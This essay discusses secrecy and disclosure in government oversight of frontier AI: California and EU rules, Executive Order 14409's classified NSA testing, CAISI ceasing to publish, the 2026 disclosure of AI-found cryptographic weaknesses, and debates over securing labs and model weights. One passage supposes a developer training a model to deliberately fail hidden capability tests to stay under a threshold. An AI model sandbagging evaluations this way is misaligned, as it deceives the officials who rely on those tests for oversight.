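Some laws require companies to disclose part of what they know. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or injury. The law exempts the summaries and the incident reports from state public records requests.

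The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a threshold of computing power. The developer must also assess the most serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so much of it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. EU legislators chose to inform officials more fully than citizens. This keeps trade secrets and methods of attack from becoming public, but the public has to trust officials to act on what they learn.

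### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models".

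Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. It also does not require officials to tell Congress or the public where the threshold lies, which models they tested or what they found. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

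The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone design a pathogen would not qualify a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

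Companies may have little freedom to refuse government demands. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on military uses of its models, according to Defense One (2026). A judge temporarily blocked parts of that action, but other companies have probably noticed it.

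The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it judges how dangerous models are while wanting to use them. Defense One reports that the agency was already using versions of Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, under special arrangements. The NSA may still be the best judge available, since few other agencies employ people who can test a model's ability to break into computers. But its conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else check its decisions, and the order doesn't provide for that.

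Attempts to see the government's AI testing framework have mostly failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of it, and in September the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out, as the AI critic Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

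Officials have a sound reason to hide the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to get the answers wrong and stay under the threshold. That reason doesn't justify hiding how many models the NSA has reviewed or the rule it uses when it wants to delay one.

Trump also obtained public promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed an accord that he published on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it relies on independent audits and internal controls, so the industry continues to regulate itself.

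### The testing centre that stopped publishing

Before the order, most of what the U.S. government told the public about particular models came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that story. Later accounts often state the instruction as fact. For example, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says simply that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

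No official document confirms the instruction. The closest is Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June, which asks two White House officials to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". But Budd refers only to "reports" of the instruction and cites the Journal, so the letter isn't independent evidence. There is better evidence that the centre stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, says this and adds that the centre had no permanent leader.

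By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the sources cited in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre never had a firm duty to publish its results. Its parent agency's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models but didn't provide for public results, according to the Congressional Research Service, so officials could stop publishing without breaking the agreements.

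### The cryptography episode on the record

The largest test of these arrangements so far came in late 2026. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, the widely used RSA system relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is quick but recovering them from the product is slow. Another common family of systems uses elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so governments had already chosen replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, based on different mathematics.

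News of two discoveries came out within a week, and many people confused them. On Monday 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Anthropic published that work. The second discovery concerns older cryptography that people use today, and nobody has published it.

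The public first heard of the second discovery on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight large technology companies backed the advice. Officials said the same day that there was no immediate threat, although researchers expected the attacks to improve (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

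On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography and promptly told the government. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early, but announced no pause in their research.

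Neither the companies nor the government said which standards were affected, or whether the weaknesses broke them or only made them somewhat less secure. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, without these details, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

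Specialists meanwhile tried to work out the secret. Tsai quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded after the NSA's advisory that a common size of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might stay secure for a while. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum ones. Even if he is wrong, outsiders learned from the warning where to look, much as they had from the lawsuit against *The Progressive*.

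The partial disclosure was still defensible, because it let people who run computer systems know to adopt the new standards without revealing to would-be attackers how to exploit the old ones. But it left the public unable to judge how urgent the danger was, and the contradictory tone of the first announcements made this worse.

### What rests on unnamed sources

The most serious claims about the government's role come from unnamed sources. On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Faisal (2026) summarised the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and noted that neither the agency nor the companies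 had confirmed or denied it.

Three days later, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had. By his account, private talks had been going on since the summer, and the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that in some ways this was "like a secret regulatory regime". He did not name his sources or the models, and he approved of what he described.

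On 8 December the NSA disputed the accounts of a requested pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The agency could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI as a whole even if it had asked two companies to stop work on one subject.

Some kind of request seems likely, since two news organisations reported one and the companies would otherwise have had little reason to argue against slowing research in their statement. The claim about a secret regulatory regime is harder to assess. The suspension mentioned by the Congressional Research Service shows that the administration has restricted at least one model, but there is no public evidence about the others. If VandeHei is right, a programme that the president's order calls voluntary has become partly compulsory without any published rule, and neither voters nor most legislators had a chance to object.

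### Would a pause have helped?

The companies drew their argument from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. In an article that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The Anthropic statement adds that cryptographers trust a system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it. If honest researchers stop looking for weaknesses, defenders won't know when to replace a system.

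The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's argument because a third group could presumably do the same. But her argument does not show that a short pause would be useless. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. If that fear was justified, each further result would give China something new to steal, and a six-month delay might be long enough for important systems to change over. Whether a pause was wise depends on how close foreign laboratories were and how well the companies guarded their work, neither of which the public knows.

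The NSA's public warning pushed everyone, including foreign governments, towards systems without the weakness. This counts against the suspicion that the agency was again protecting its own code-breaking, as in its earlier dispute with academic cryptographers. People might suspect this because a weakness that only American agencies know about is valuable to them. Even a complete failure of today's encryption would probably not endanger humanity, but the episode is relevant because the same officials, working under the same rules, would presumably handle an AI model that did endanger humanity.

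### Proposals to lock down the laboratories

Some writers want far more secrecy than this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that AI companies protect their discoveries no better than ordinary technology firms do, and that China will steal them. He wants companies to vet their staff strictly, disconnect key computers from the internet and do sensitive research in rooms built for handling secrets. He doubts they can do this alone and expects the government eventually to take charge of the most advanced work. He thinks a secure lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and make its models safe. The race models support his argument to the extent that a leak leaves the leader less room to be cautious.

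Unlike nuclear weapons information, AI research is not currently classified from the moment it is created. The investor Marc Andreessen said in 2024 that officials in the Biden administration had told him they could classify whole areas of the mathematics behind AI. He didn't name the officials, and no such rule followed.

Critics of Aschenbrenner have used Sears's theory that great powers fail to protect humanity when a story about national rivalry prevails. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman argues that essays like *Situational Awareness* help that story prevail. If officials come to see AI mainly as a weapon that China must not get first, they will find it harder to agree with China on limits, even if both governments fear losing control of the technology.

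Official language since then fits Futerman's description. In his order, Trump promises "an America First cybersecurity effort" and "global AI dominance", and mentions no danger that Americans share with other people. This doesn't show that secrecy produced the national framing, because the White House published those words before the classified testing began. But secrecy could still entrench the framing, because an intelligence agency now decides which capabilities count as dangerous, and outsiders who think it has chosen too narrowly can't see what it measured.

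A government that publishes more AI evaluations may not give the public a wider view of the risks, because it might simply publish more about its rivals' failings. In his letter, Budd praised CAISI's published work partly because it compared Chinese models with American ones and helped developers "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

Other people think that companies can protect their models from theft while telling officials and the public what the models can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued for a version of this view in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He argued that a few people working in isolation would be less likely than the wider scientific community to notice that a model was unsafe, and that secrecy would give those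 few too much power. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere were also a small group working in secret.

This third view is the most convincing, because the information that needs protecting is mostly separate from the information the public needs. Thieves want a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, or the methods for producing them, while citizens and legislators want to know what the model can do, what tests it failed and who decided to release it. Britain's AI Security Institute has published trends from its tests of more than 30 models, which suggests that a government office can work with companies' confidential models and still inform the public. Sometimes the two kinds of information overlap. Announcing that a model can break a particular code, for example, would reveal to rivals that the code is breakable, so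 officials might reasonably delay the announcement until people have had time to switch.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The case for guarding AI model weights is stronger than the case for guarding bomb designs ever was, because stolen weights are more useful to a thief. Even with Klaus Fuchs's help, the Soviet Union had to create a new industry before it could build a bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips and electricity to run it. The need for tacit knowledge, which slowed weapons programmes, gives little protection here because training has already built the skill into the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that no company could yet stop a determined effort by the most capable states.

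The case for hiding ideas is weaker, because other researchers rediscover them quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but concealed its raw reasoning and most details of its training. Four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model and an account of its methods. The idea behind the hydrogen bomb stayed hidden for far longer. Like the newcomers at Livermore, DeepSeek's researchers knew that their goal was achievable, a hint that a company gives its competitors as soon as it sells a product.

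The shift from governments to companies also makes officials more dependent on companies for information. Officials controlled the Manhattan Project's secrets, but in 2026 the NSA learned of the weaknesses in current cryptography because two companies chose to report them. AI companies may now have the advantage over officials that Weber thought officials had over politicians. Classifying the research would not remove this advantage, since the companies would still employ the people who understand the models. It would mainly stop journalists, academics and customers from checking what the companies tell the government, some of which they can check now.

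Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, in buildings that use as much power as a town, so governments can restrict chip sales and track where the chips go without classifying any research. These controls work less well once a model exists, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

Some dangers from AI, unlike those from nuclear weapons, can also be reduced by fixing what is vulnerable. Engineers can replace weak cryptography, but they can't make a city resistant to a hydrogen bomb. Keeping the weaknesses secret protects people during the replacement, and the need for secrecy will fade as systems change over. Secrecy can't protect encrypted messages that adversaries store now to read later, which the NSA warns is already happening. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing over their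 own systems by the middle of 2027, but their statement gives no date for publishing what they found.
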